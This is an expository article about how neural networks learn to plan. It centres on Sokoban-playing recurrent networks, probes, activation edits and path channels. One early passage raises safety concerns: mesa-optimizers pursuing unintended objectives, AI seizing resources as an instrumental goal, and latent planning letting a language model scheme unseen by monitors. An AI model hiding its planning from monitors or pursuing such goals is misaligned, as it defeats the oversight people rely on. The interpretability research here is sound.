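# Planning in neural networks: how and when models learn to plan, and whether planning can be confined to scratchpads

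## What planning means in a neural network

Some artificial neural networks learn to plan, meaning that they choose an action by first working out what they could do later and what would result. The planning procedure arises during training, which adjusts the network until it scores well at a task. Chess programs have looked ahead for decades, but programmers wrote that procedure by hand. The most detailed evidence of learned planning comes from small networks that play games, especially Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back. Researchers now ask whether language models also learn to plan. The question matters for safety because people can read a plan that a model writes down, but not one that stays inside the network.

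### Networks, passes and scratchpads

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, arranged in layers. The input, such as a game board or a piece of text, is represented as numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, and passes on the results, called activations. The activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

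A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one time step to the next, so what it computed before its first move is still available at its second. Researchers can give it extra rounds of computation, called thinking steps, by feeding it the same board several times and ignoring its moves. A transformer, the design behind most language models, instead sends a text through a fixed number of layers, drawing at each position on the activations at earlier positions, and produces one token, which is a word or a piece of one. It then adds the token to the text and runs again.

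A language model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers. This text is called its scratchpad, or chain of thought. Each token goes back in as input, so later passes can build on it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) contrasts these visible steps with latent planning, which takes place entirely in a model's activations.

The game-playing networks mostly learned by model-free reinforcement learning. The network acts, the game returns a reward, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. "Model-free" means that nobody gives the network a simulator of the game or a search procedure. The network could still build its own. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), from DeepMind, explores that possibility.

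### Planning, heuristics and memory

Planning means choosing present actions by working out possible future actions and their results. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them in deciding what to do. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually add that the agent must consult an explicit world model, a component that simulates its surroundings. A model-free agent lacks one by definition, so Bush and colleagues require only that it predict consequences in some way. Their definition is close to the one in classical AI, where planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal.

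*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. Having a plan therefore requires less than searching for one, since a network could have a plan without comparing it with others.

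The main alternative to planning as an explanation for clever behaviour is the heuristic, a learned rule that maps a situation to an action without working out what follows. A good heuristic for box-pushing puzzles is "never push a box into a corner that has no target". Enough heuristics together can look like foresight, and for some tasks they are sufficient. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

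A memorised sequence of actions is not planning either. A network that has seen one maze ten thousand times could store the turns and replay them. Hubinger and colleagues note that such a list takes a lot of space to store for a long maze, whereas a general method for finding paths is short and works on every maze. Training that favours compact solutions could therefore produce a general path-finding method even from a single maze. Guez and colleagues used puzzles with randomly generated layouts to rule out memorisation.

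Stored information is easier to mistake for a plan. A transformer often computes something early because it may be useful later. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) observe in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that, in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and that deleting this representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This is still not planning in their sense, because the stored word must also influence the words before it, and "Austin" had no part in producing "is". Any model would write "is" there, whether or not it knew the capital.

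If heuristics are so good, why would training ever produce anything more expensive? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a budget $P$ of optimisation power, measured in bits, where one bit halves the space of candidate policies. Say the network itself does $x$ bits of searching whenever it meets a situation, and that producing a network capable of this costs $f(x)$ of the budget. Each situation then receives

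$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits in total. The fraction is what training can spend on ready-made rules for that one situation, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The $x$ does not shrink, because the network spends it afresh on whatever is in front of it. Varied environments therefore favour networks that search, and narrow ones favour rules. The model assumes a good deal, for instance that no two kinds of situation share any part of a policy, and Hubinger and colleagues present it only as a sketch of an argument.

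Safety researchers care about planning because a network might plan towards an objective its programmers did not choose. Training is an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible weights for ones that score well. If the resulting network also searches through possible plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer. The programmers wrote the training objective but not this internal one. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its objective may be "reach doors" or "reach red things", and its behaviour looks the same either way until it meets a blue door, when it might navigate competently to the wrong object. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk about his work at the research organisation FAR AI, Garriga-Alonso (2023) connected this with a broader worry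 that, because seizing resources is an intermediate step towards many long-term goals, an AI that plans for goals its makers do not understand could be dangerous almost whatever those goals are. Hanna and Ameisen add that latent planning could let a language model scheme without alerting its monitors. The same concern motivates the proposal to make models plan in the scratchpad.

### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence can suggest that a network plans, though none is fully conclusive. From easiest to hardest to obtain, they are: its behaviour improves with more computation, researchers can read its future actions from its activations, they can change those actions by editing the activations, and they can find the planning algorithm in its weights.

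Guez and colleagues took what they call a behaviourist approach, identifying planning by its effects rather than by a particular mechanism. They expected an agent that plans to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra thinking time. The benefit from extra thinking time is the most telling of these effects. A rule that looks up an answer doesn't improve with more time, so if extra thinking steps let a network solve puzzles it would otherwise fail, repeating some computation inside it is improving the result.

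That computation need not be planning. A network might need several rounds just to spread information across the board, after which ordinary heuristics could take over. Bush and colleagues raise the more general possibility that complex learned heuristics might produce planning-like behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues go further, arguing that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure rather than its behaviour, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle.

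Researchers usually look for planning with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. A linear probe has one list of weights, $w_c$, for each possible answer $c$. It multiplies these weights by the activations $g$, adds up the products to get a score, $w_c \cdot g$, and predicts the answer with the highest score. If a probe can predict from the activations at move one what the network will do at move twenty, then those activations already contain information about move twenty. But the probe might be computing the answer itself, so Bush and colleagues also trained comparison probes on the raw board. These do much worse than probes on the activations if the network has computed the answer.

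However, a successful probe doesn't prove that a network is planning. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on forever. A probe could predict its output far in advance, even though the model does no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses. This problem arises in practice too. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that earlier probes of a Sokoban network had relied partly on activations that merely correlated with its plan.

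**Editing the activations.** In an intervention, a researcher changes activations on purpose and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues did this in about the simplest way possible, by adding a probe's weights for the desired answer to the activations:

$$g' = g + w_c$$

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues combined reading and editing in a single definition. They call a plan "causally represented" if a simple model $m$ can recover each future action $a_k$ from the network's current state $z_t$ and the future situation $s_k$, with $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$, and if this still holds after someone alters $z_t$. Activations that meet both conditions are a plan representation, meaning that they encode future actions and help cause them.

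A change in behaviour proves little unless it is the predicted change, because a strong enough edit can make an agent act at random. For this reason, Bush and colleagues compared their edits with edits along random directions. But even an intervention that works perfectly doesn't show how the network produced the plan. A heuristic might write a complete route into the activations all at once, and the network would then follow it, and any edits to it, just as a planner would. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had strong evidence that their network represented a plan and used it, but very little evidence of search. They concluded with low confidence that it did not search by comparing plans.

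A network's weights stay the same for every input, so an account of its planning algorithm based on the weights is not limited to the cases a researcher tested. Taufeeque and colleagues attempted such an account in 2025 for a network that plays Sokoban. They describe the result as partial, because 21 of the 96 channels in the network's hidden state have no label and the unexplained part could still do something important. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, reports that the network has only 1.28 million weights, compared with 124 million for GPT-2 small, which is itself tiny beside current language models.

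Reading the weights also does not settle what to call the mechanism found there. The 2025 paper presents its network as a mesa-optimizer, on the grounds that stronger candidate paths suppress weaker ones and that a path's strength works roughly like an estimate of its value, though it notes several differences from an ordinary value estimate. This mechanism looks like planning by Bush and colleagues' requirements. The claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer seems more open to dispute under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires the system to represent its objective explicitly.

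### Hard cases

Two robots could each walk a mile north every day for different reasons. One has the North Pole as its destination, while the other follows a rule to walk a mile north each day. As long as nothing gets in their way, they move identically, so a record of their past behaviour can't show which robot has the destination.

The robot with the destination does not necessarily plan how to get there. If it merely links "pole" to "north" and sets off, it has a goal and a heuristic. It plans only if it works out where walking north will take it. Open water across the route would help distinguish the two cases, because a planner can turn aside well before the shore, while a robot following only the rule walks straight in. However, someone could add a rule about water, then one about crevasses, and for any fixed list of obstacles the rules can match the planner's behavior. This is why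 unfamiliar situations are such useful evidence, and why researchers ultimately want to examine the model's internal computations.

When a strong chess player glances at a position and sacrifices a knight because she has seen the pattern before, she is applying a heuristic rather than planning. Her instinct may come from having planned similar moves years ago. Even if the pattern reminds her of a five-move sequence, she is still relying on memory. She starts to plan when she checks whether the sequence works against the replies available in this position.

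Guez and colleagues consider a harder version of this case, in which a deep network is trained on examples from a planning program until it imitates the program almost perfectly. They were reluctant to exclude such a network from the definition of planning, and preferred to judge by behaviour. If planning is defined as working out future actions, however, near-perfect imitation doesn't establish whether the network plans. It may have learned a very large number of patterns, or it may have learned to search, and finding out would require examining its internal computation. For a game as varied as chess, the toy model gives some reason to expect search.

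The last case is a poet who knows before she writes a line that it will end with "rabbit". She is planning if she works back from that word to decide what comes before it, for example by bringing in hunger and a carrot so that the rabbit makes sense when it arrives. If she writes whatever comes to her and adds "rabbit" at the end, she has a target but no plan.

Hanna and Ameisen turn this difference into two conditions for language models, and they count a model as planning only if it meets both. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce it. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context that the word fits. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires that some component of the activations encode a future token, and that subtracting that component affect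 whether the token appears. Neither definition requires the model to compare possible rhymes. A poet who always takes the first rhyme that occurs to her, then writes a line leading up to it, would meet Hanna and Ameisen's conditions without doing anything Taufeeque and colleagues would call search.

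## Extra thinking time in networks that play Sokoban

A Sokoban level is a grid of floor squares and walls, with some boxes and an equal number of target squares. The player moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it, as long as the square beyond is free. The player solves the level by getting every box onto a target. Guez and colleagues used levels of 10 by 10 squares with four boxes. The outer squares are always walls, which leaves an 8 by 8 area for play. The whole board is always visible, so the player only has to find the right moves.

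Sokoban is hard because the player can't pull boxes. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest example of a fatal mistake, which is pushing a box into a corner that has no target. Other mistakes are harder to foresee, such as leaving one box in a passage that another box must later go through. The player may make twenty more sensible moves before reaching the blockage, and by then no sequence of moves can undo it.

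During training, the network earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, and it loses 1 point for each box it pushes off. It also lost 0.01 points per move in Guez and colleagues' experiments, and 0.1 when Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the work at FAR AI, so a thirty-move solution lost 0.3 points in one case and 3 in the other. Both groups also discounted later rewards by 3% per move, so to a network thirty moves from the end, the 10-point bonus is worth only $10 \times 0.97^{30} \approx 4$ points. These rewards favour quick solutions, and they favour getting boxes onto targets early, which is often a mistake in Sokoban.

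### A memory for every square

Guez and colleagues built their network from ConvLSTMs, which have no structure designed for planning. An LSTM is a standard recurrent component that keeps a memory and learns when to overwrite it. A ConvLSTM does this on a grid, here with a separate memory of 32 numbers for each square of the board. It updates each memory using only that square and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere. The network's hidden state is therefore laid out like the board.

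At each update, a square's memory $c$ and output $h$ change as follows:

$$c' = k \odot c + w \odot u, \qquad h' = r \odot \tanh(c')$$

Here $u$ is the proposed new content, and $k$, $w$ and $r$ are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much to keep, how much to write and how much to pass on. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The network recomputes $u$ and the gates each time from the board and its own recent outputs.

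The main version has three of these layers. An encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers, $i_t$, which goes to every layer. Each layer also receives the output of the layer below, and the top layer's output returns to the bottom layer on the next pass. The network runs the whole stack, $f$, three times before each move:

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

The state $s_t$ contains all the memories and outputs and carries over to the next move. After the third pass, a few ordinary layers convert the result into a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. Guez and colleagues call this design a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). DRC(3,3) has three layers and three passes per move, and DRC(1,1) has one of each.

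Each layer uses information only from neighbouring squares, so information about a distant wall could take many updates to reach a square. To speed this up, the network takes the maximum and average of each channel across the whole board after each pass and sends them to every square. This is fast but crude, because these values don't show where anything is.

With nine layers of computation per move to use for whatever earned reward, the network did very well. Guez and colleagues tested it on levels it had not seen in training, against other networks trained in the same way:

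| Network | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network without recurrence | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, which simulates futures with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| Plain LSTM, three layers and three passes | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC, with a structure like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
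| VIN, with a structure like a classical planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

The three networks with built-in planning machinery all scored lower than the plain convolutional network, though I2A's developers had reported 90% for it under somewhat different training conditions. After training only on four-box levels, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance on seven-box levels, while DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%. Bush and colleagues say that DRC networks also outperform MuZero at Sokoban, although MuZero learns a model of its game and searches with it.

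However, high scores are weak evidence of planning. The ResNet keeps no memory between moves and solves 96% of these levels, so a single pass per move through a good network is enough for most of them.

### Thinking before the first move

Guez and colleagues tested whether their trained networks would benefit from thinking steps at the start of a level, during which the agent stands still. With six of these steps, DRC(3,3) runs its stack 21 times before its first real move instead of three.

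On the same 5,000 levels of medium difficulty, five DRC networks solved about 5% more levels when given up to ten thinking steps each. A plain LSTM, which stores its memory as a single list instead of a grid, did not improve. Extra passes through a recurrent network therefore do not help automatically, and their benefit depends on what the network has learned to do with them. But the LSTM was also a much weaker player, and may have learned too little for extra time to help.

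Guez and colleagues chose the medium levels by training a DRC(1,1) whose memory they wiped after every move, and keeping the levels that it failed ten times in a row. One pass through one layer was not enough to solve these levels, so they are a good place to look for a benefit from more computation. The 5% gain doesn't carry over to ordinary levels, because DRC(3,3) already solves 99% of them.

### Levels gained and lost

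The 2024 replication by Taufeeque and colleagues found nearly the same effect. After two billion steps of training, their DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of medium levels with no thinking steps and 81.3% with six. Beyond six, the success rate levelled off and then fell slightly. The network has 1,285,125 parameters. Guez and colleagues had reported more than two million for theirs, but they later told the FAR AI team that some of their parameter counts were typos and that the networks were of comparable size. A ResNet with more than twice as many parameters as the new DRC solved 59.4% of medium levels, and it could not use thinking steps because it had no hidden state to update.

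Six thinking steps let the network solve 6.87% of all levels that it had previously failed, but made it fail 2.23% that it had previously solved, for a net gain of 4.7 percentage points. It recovered about three in ten of its earlier failures and lost about one in 34 of its earlier successes. It also found a better-scoring solution to 19% of levels and a worse one to 5%. More computation usually helps, but it can also make the network's answer worse.

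The recovered levels tend to be hard, meaning that their shortest solutions are long. Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the recovered levels with the effort that A\*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve each one, and found no clear relationship. If the network is searching, it doesn't have trouble with the same levels as A\*.

On levels that it solved only with thinking steps, the network seems to have failed without them mostly because it is greedy by default. It put its first box on a target about four moves too early, whereas with thinking steps it took longer to place the first three boxes and went on to finish the level. Part of the benefit is that a network forced to stand still can't make a disastrous opening move. That can't be the whole explanation, because even without thinking steps the first box typically reached its target after move six, when the forced wait would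 have been over.

In one level, the network without thinking steps pushed a box one square to the right and then, while moving a second box to its target, blocked a third box from reaching its target. With six thinking steps, it moved the second box first, which left room for the others. But in another level, thinking made the network slower. Without thinking steps, it moved one box partway and finished moving it on the way back, but after thinking it chose an order that needed more backtracking.

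The network's greedy play may not be a defect, because training optimised the score, which only partly depends on how many levels the network solves. Each move carries a penalty and later rewards are discounted, so a network that collects easy points and occasionally gets stuck can score well over thousands of levels, most of which are easy.

### Pacing

Without intervention, the network sometimes walks in a circle. The agent touches no box and returns to where it started, so the board is unchanged. A four-move circle loses 0.4 points in the FAR AI setup and delays every later reward, but it also gives the network four more moves' worth of computation before it has to push anything. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to circle for this reason.

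They recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels. Most began within the first five moves, when a wrong push can do the most damage, and giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles. In a more exact test, whenever the agent was about to begin a cycle of $N$ moves, they made it stand still for $N$ thinking steps instead. Either way, the board and the player end up in the same position after the same amount of computation, so standing still should work just as well if the cycle only provides computation.

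Standing still was a good but imperfect substitute for pacing. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, a summary for general readers, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report that 82.39% of cycles disappeared when the agent stood still instead, meaning that no new cycle began during the next $N$ moves. After a cycle that the agent had actually walked, the figure was 98.8%. In at least 60% of cases, the agent then followed the same path for at least thirty moves as it had after pacing. Thirty moves is the median length of a solution in the training levels.

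The cycles might instead be leftovers that training had not yet removed. Taufeeque and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that their ResNet almost never moves in cycles, although it plays worse. But I would expect that of a network without memory, whichever explanation is right.

Such a network tends to repeat its choice whenever it returns to the same position, so a single cycle can trap it permanently, and training penalizes that far more heavily than a few wasted moves. The comparison shows that training could remove cycles that trap the network, but not whether it would have removed cycles that only waste a few moves.

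Better evidence comes from the plan that Taufeeque and colleagues could read from the network's activations, which improved faster per move during cycles than at comparable moments in levels without them. Pacing therefore helps the network plan, but it is unclear whether the network paces for that purpose. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was currently in a cycle did little better than guessing, which suggests that the network does not represent the fact that it is pacing. In a small level designed to have two equally good routes, the agent took three steps along one, came back and took the other, which looks more like a change of plan than an attempt to gain time. Some cycles may occur because the agent has to move before its computation has settled, and its first steps turn out to be in the wrong direction.

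### Could heuristics explain it?

Taufeeque and colleagues thought the behaviour strongly suggested a search algorithm, but they could not rule out multi-step heuristics, which are rules that take several rounds of computation to apply. The simplest possible explanation is that thinking steps only give information time to cross the board. A layer passes information one square in each direction, so nine layers can carry it about nine squares per move. That is enough to cross the board in a straight line, but not to follow a long route around walls.

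They reply that the shortcut already sends information everywhere at once, and that the ResNet plays worse even though it takes in information from much further away in a single pass. They rightly call this weak evidence, because the shortcut's maximum and average can't describe a winding corridor. They also adapted the network to larger boards and built levels in which it had to push boxes through a series of zigzag lanes. It succeeded on boards up to 15 by 15 and failed on every larger one, often after getting the boxes through some of the lanes, so its reach along a route does seem limited.

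Thinking steps might also help only by making the network deeper. Running the same layers again resembles adding layers, and extra layers could extract more elaborate features of the board without working out future moves. Anokhin and colleagues compared repeating layers with adding them by training Sokoban networks of many shapes with roughly equal computation per move. Networks that carried their state between moves stopped benefiting from extra layers at a depth of two to four. Networks that started afresh on each move were still improving at sixteen layers with the largest budget, and they scored lower in every setting. Work done on earlier moves evidently remains useful later and can partly replace depth. Planning would have this effect, but so would any other calculation that takes many rounds to finish.

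The benefit of extra thinking time levels off, which fits the search interpretation a little poorly. Guez and colleagues ran a conventional tree search, guided by a small DRC, on their hardest levels. It solved 94% of them in ten hours, while their best network playing alone solved 80% in under 48 minutes. A search program can keep examining new possibilities for as long as it has time, whereas the FAR AI network gets nearly all of the benefit on medium levels from six thinking steps. There are exceptions on larger boards, including one level that the network solved only after 128 thinking steps. It solved another level with up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more.

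Some of the agent's failures are also strange for a planner. In one training level, it pushes a box onto a target, pushes it off to make room for a second box, then removes the second to put the first back, and repeats this indefinitely. Looking a few moves ahead ought to reveal the problem. But these failures are only weak evidence that the agent doesn't plan, because Taufeeque and colleagues say they are rare, and people also get stuck in loops even though they can plan.

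Behaviour rules out a network that simply looks up its answer, but it can't distinguish between more sophisticated methods. Suppose one network extends possible routes for each box square by square and drops those that reach a dead end. Another repeatedly applies a local rule, marking a square as dangerous if the squares around it are dangerous, until the marks stop changing, and then keeps its boxes away from the marked squares. Both would play better with extra thinking time, need more of it on longer levels and make premature pushes when given too little, but only the first would have worked out any future moves. To tell them apart, researchers have to look for those moves in the hidden state, where Taufeeque and colleagues later found them.

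## How a Sokoban network stores and builds its plan

If a Sokoban network works out its moves in advance, its hidden state should contain some record of them before it acts. Bush and colleagues guessed that the network could store its plan one square at a time, much as a person might draw arrows on the board, because a push affects only the squares next to the player and the network keeps a separate memory for every square.

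### Reading the arrows

Bush and colleagues looked for two kinds of arrow for each square. One gives the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the other gives the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each arrow points up, down, left or right, or is replaced by "never" if the move won't happen again during the level. The correct arrows depend on what this particular network goes on to do, so they let it finish each level and then labelled the earlier positions.

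The researchers then used a linear probe to predict a square's arrow from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. The probe has 32 weights for each of the five answers, or 160 in total, far too few to solve Sokoban by itself. On most boards the answer for most squares is "never", so plain accuracy would be misleading, and the researchers used the macro F1 score instead. The F1 score for an answer is high only if the probe is usually right when it gives that answer and also identifies most of the squares where that answer is correct. Macro F1 averages the scores for the five answers with equal weight, so a probe that always answered "never" could not score above 20%.

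The same kind of probe did far worse when trained on the raw board. Giving it a three-by-three patch instead of a single square helped considerably, but the larger patch made almost no difference to the probes on the hidden state. This is because the network has already gathered information from the surrounding squares and stored the result at the square in question.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own network, using the hardest levels and all three layers at once. These reached F1 scores of 86.4% for box pushes and 72.3% for the player's steps. The box probe also identified more than 90% of pushes fifty steps before they happened, well beyond the thirty moves it takes to solve the median training level. That figure counts only pushes that did happen, so predicting too many pushes could inflate it. The F1 score is a safer summary because it also penalises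 false predictions.

The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Most of their mistakes are in the player's own path, especially where the player walks without pushing anything. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network first plans routes for the boxes and then works out how the player walks. The arrows become more accurate with more computation. When the agent had to stand still for five time steps, the F1 score rose over the fifteen passes this allowed.

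In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor to the nearest target. Pushing it there would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box and its target. Over the next few passes, the arrows through the corridor disappeared and a longer route replaced them. In another level, the arrows at first sent two boxes to the same target. Only one of them could reach another target, and the network soon redirected that box. Bush and colleagues picked these examples from levels they had designed for the purpose, so they show that the network can revise its plan but not how often it does.

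They also ran a more systematic test, which helps with a problem left over from the behavioural experiments. Each level had a corridor with a box and a target at the far end, another target in the entrance, and a second box beside the entrance. Pushing the second box onto the entrance target earned a point immediately, but it sealed the corridor and made the level unsolvable. The agent needed more thinking steps to avoid this trap when the corridor was longer. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was fourteen.

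A rule that spreads danger marks from square to square would cause the same delay, but in the examples Bush and colleagues drew, the probe picked up future steps. The player's path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and once it reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the nearby box out of the way.

### Writing a plan into the hidden state

A probe could read all this from activations even if the network never used them, so Bush and colleagues tested whether writing arrows into the activations would change the agent's route. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which a box could take a short or a long route to its target. Without edits, the agent always chose the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at the squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate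 direction at the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Player's path, probe's weights | Player's path, random weights | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

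Random edits of a similar size often worked too, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the squares on the short route. Their success rate varied between sets of random weights, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The evidence is clearest for box routes in the third layer, where random edits almost never worked.

Edits could also help the agent. In another 200 levels with corridor traps, the agent always failed unless it had thinking steps. Writing in the arrow for entering the corridor, or the one for pushing the nearby box aside, let it solve some of these levels without thinking steps. How well each edit worked depended on the layer. In the second layer, the arrow for the player's path was highly effective, while the arrow for the box did no better than a random edit.

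Taufeeque and colleagues objected that handcrafted levels like these mostly don't require long-term planning, and they tested their own probes on the hardest standard levels. Simply adding the probe's weights was not precise enough there. If $p$ is the probe's weights for the desired direction and $h$ is the activations, they used

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

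This edit makes the smallest change that raises the direction's score, $h \cdot p$, to a chosen level $\alpha$, and does nothing if the score is already that high. Another edit sets the other directions' scores to zero. Across 24,000 tests, the box changed direction as intended 49.3% of the time, while edits to the player's path worked 7.1% of the time.

The researchers noticed that the network seemed to resist edits that would get a box stuck, such as pushing it against a wall it would later have to leave. They therefore also reported a best case, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works. This raised the success rates to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player. But three independent attempts at the original rates would succeed at least once about 87% of the time for boxes and 20% for the player. The higher rates are roughly what extra attempts alone would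 produce, so they don't show that the network was avoiding stuck boxes.

When the edits stop, the network usually replaces a bad plan with a better one. In a nearly empty level, the agent followed the edited route for the four steps that the edits lasted, then switched to a shorter route on the fifth. The hidden state still contains information about all the unedited squares, and the network keeps using it to revise the plan.

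### Playing on larger boards

The network's final layers work only on a 10 by 10 board because they flatten the grid into a list of fixed length. The recurrent layers can process other sizes because they apply the same weights at every square. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final layers, which have about 800,000 parameters, with a 135-parameter set of probes that reads the next move at each square and pools the results over the board. Its moves matched the original network's 77.9% of the time on medium levels.

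They tested the altered network, without retraining it, on human-designed levels. It solved 221 of 486 levels that fit within the original board, 38 of 203 that exceeded it in one dimension and 64 of 484 that exceeded it in both. The largest levels had three to four times the area of a training level. These success rates are low, but many of the levels are difficult for people too, and the crude replacement must have caused some of the failures. The network's successes suggest that the recurrent layers do most of the planning and that their method does not depend on the exact size of the board.

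### Path channels

Each square's memory holds 32 numbers in each of the network's three layers. Within a layer, the first number from every square forms one channel, the second forms another, and so on, making 96 channels in total. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and found that many, which they call path channels, showed directions of movement that anyone could read without a probe. A strong activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will go right. The channels aren't perfectly aligned with the board, and in some, a negative number marks the path.

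Twenty channels hold box pushes, ten hold the player's steps and another 29 combine several directions. The remaining 37 include eight that mark objects such as targets and eight that hold the next move. To test whether the box channels describe the future, the researchers tried to predict their activations from the current contents of each square, and the correlation was below 20%. When they added the agent's later moves, the correlation rose to 66.4%.

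Some directions have short-term channels, which cover about the next ten moves, and long-term channels, which cover moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. Suppose one box must go right from a square and, much later, another must go down from it. At first, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel on that square, while the long-term "down" channel stores the later push. Once the first box has gone, the suppression ends and the later push moves into the short-term "down" channel.

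To turn its plan into a move, the network copies each box push to the square behind the box, where the player must stand. It adds a path to that square, picks out the step at the player's current position, and spreads that step across the whole board, where the final layers read it.

To test whether the path channels carry the plan from one time step to the next, the researchers erased their previous values and let the network recompute them from what remained. This cut the success rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the success rate by 41.3%.

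They also edited the channels directly to make the agent change its move. As in the earlier best-case test, any alternative move counted as a success:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Player channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe from 2024 | 82.5% |
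| Player probe from 2024 | 20.7% |

The first two rows provide little evidence about planning because those channels sit just before the network's output. The path channels are more informative. Their improvement over the old probe is within the margin of error for boxes but large for the player's steps. The channels for the player's steps might do better still if the test excluded moments when the player is pushing a box, since they have no effect then.

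### Growing a route from both ends

Once Taufeeque and colleagues had found where the network stores its arrows, they could examine the weights that connect them. A convolutional layer updates each square by applying a small grid of weights, called a kernel, to the square and its neighbours. If a channel stands for "push right", the kernel from that channel to itself shows how one planned push affects the next.

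In a simplified form, let $R(x,y)$ and $D(x,y)$ be the strengths of the plans to push a box right or down from a square, with $x$ increasing to the right and $y$ increasing downwards. Each update then works roughly like this:

$$R'(x,y) = mR(x,y) - sD(x,y) + a\,[R(x-1,y)+R(x+1,y)] + t\,[D(x,y-1)+D(x+1,y)] + e(x,y)$$

The term with $a$ extends a route in a straight line, both forwards and backwards. A box pushed right from $x-1$ arrives at $x$, so a plan to push it right from $x-1$ suggests pushing it right again from $x$. Working backwards, if pushing right from $x+1$ leads to a target, then so does pushing right from $x$. The term with $t$ does the same for turns. In the trained network the straight connections are stronger than the turning ones, so routes tend to turn only when they can't continue straight. The researchers call these weights plan extension kernels. They contain part of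 the rules of Sokoban, where a box ends up after a push, even though nobody gave the network a simulator.

The last term, $e$, comes from the board. It starts routes by adding positive values beside boxes and targets, and stops them by adding negative values at walls and at the ends of routes. In the short-term channels, the first two terms create a winner-takes-all competition between different directions on the same square. A direction strengthens itself through $m$ and weakens its rival through $s$ until only one survives.

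### One level by hand

In the level below, the box starts on A and its target is H. The player starts in the top left corner, and walls surround the whole area.

$$\begin{array}{cccc}
\text{player} & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot\\
\cdot & A & B & C\\
\cdot & D & \text{wall} & E\\
\cdot & F & G & H
\end{array}$$

The box can go down through D and F, then right through G. Or it can go right through B and C, then down through E. Both routes take four pushes.

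The first update puts weak "down" and "right" arrows on A, because the box is there. It also puts "right" on G and "down" on E, because either push would move a box onto the target. On the next update, the routes grow forwards from the box and backwards from the target. "Down" spreads from A to D and "right" spreads from A to B, while "right" spreads back from G to F and "down" spreads back from E to C. Both routes are now complete. "Down" would also spread from D to F, but there is a wall below F, so a negative value cancels it. The same happens to "right" on C.

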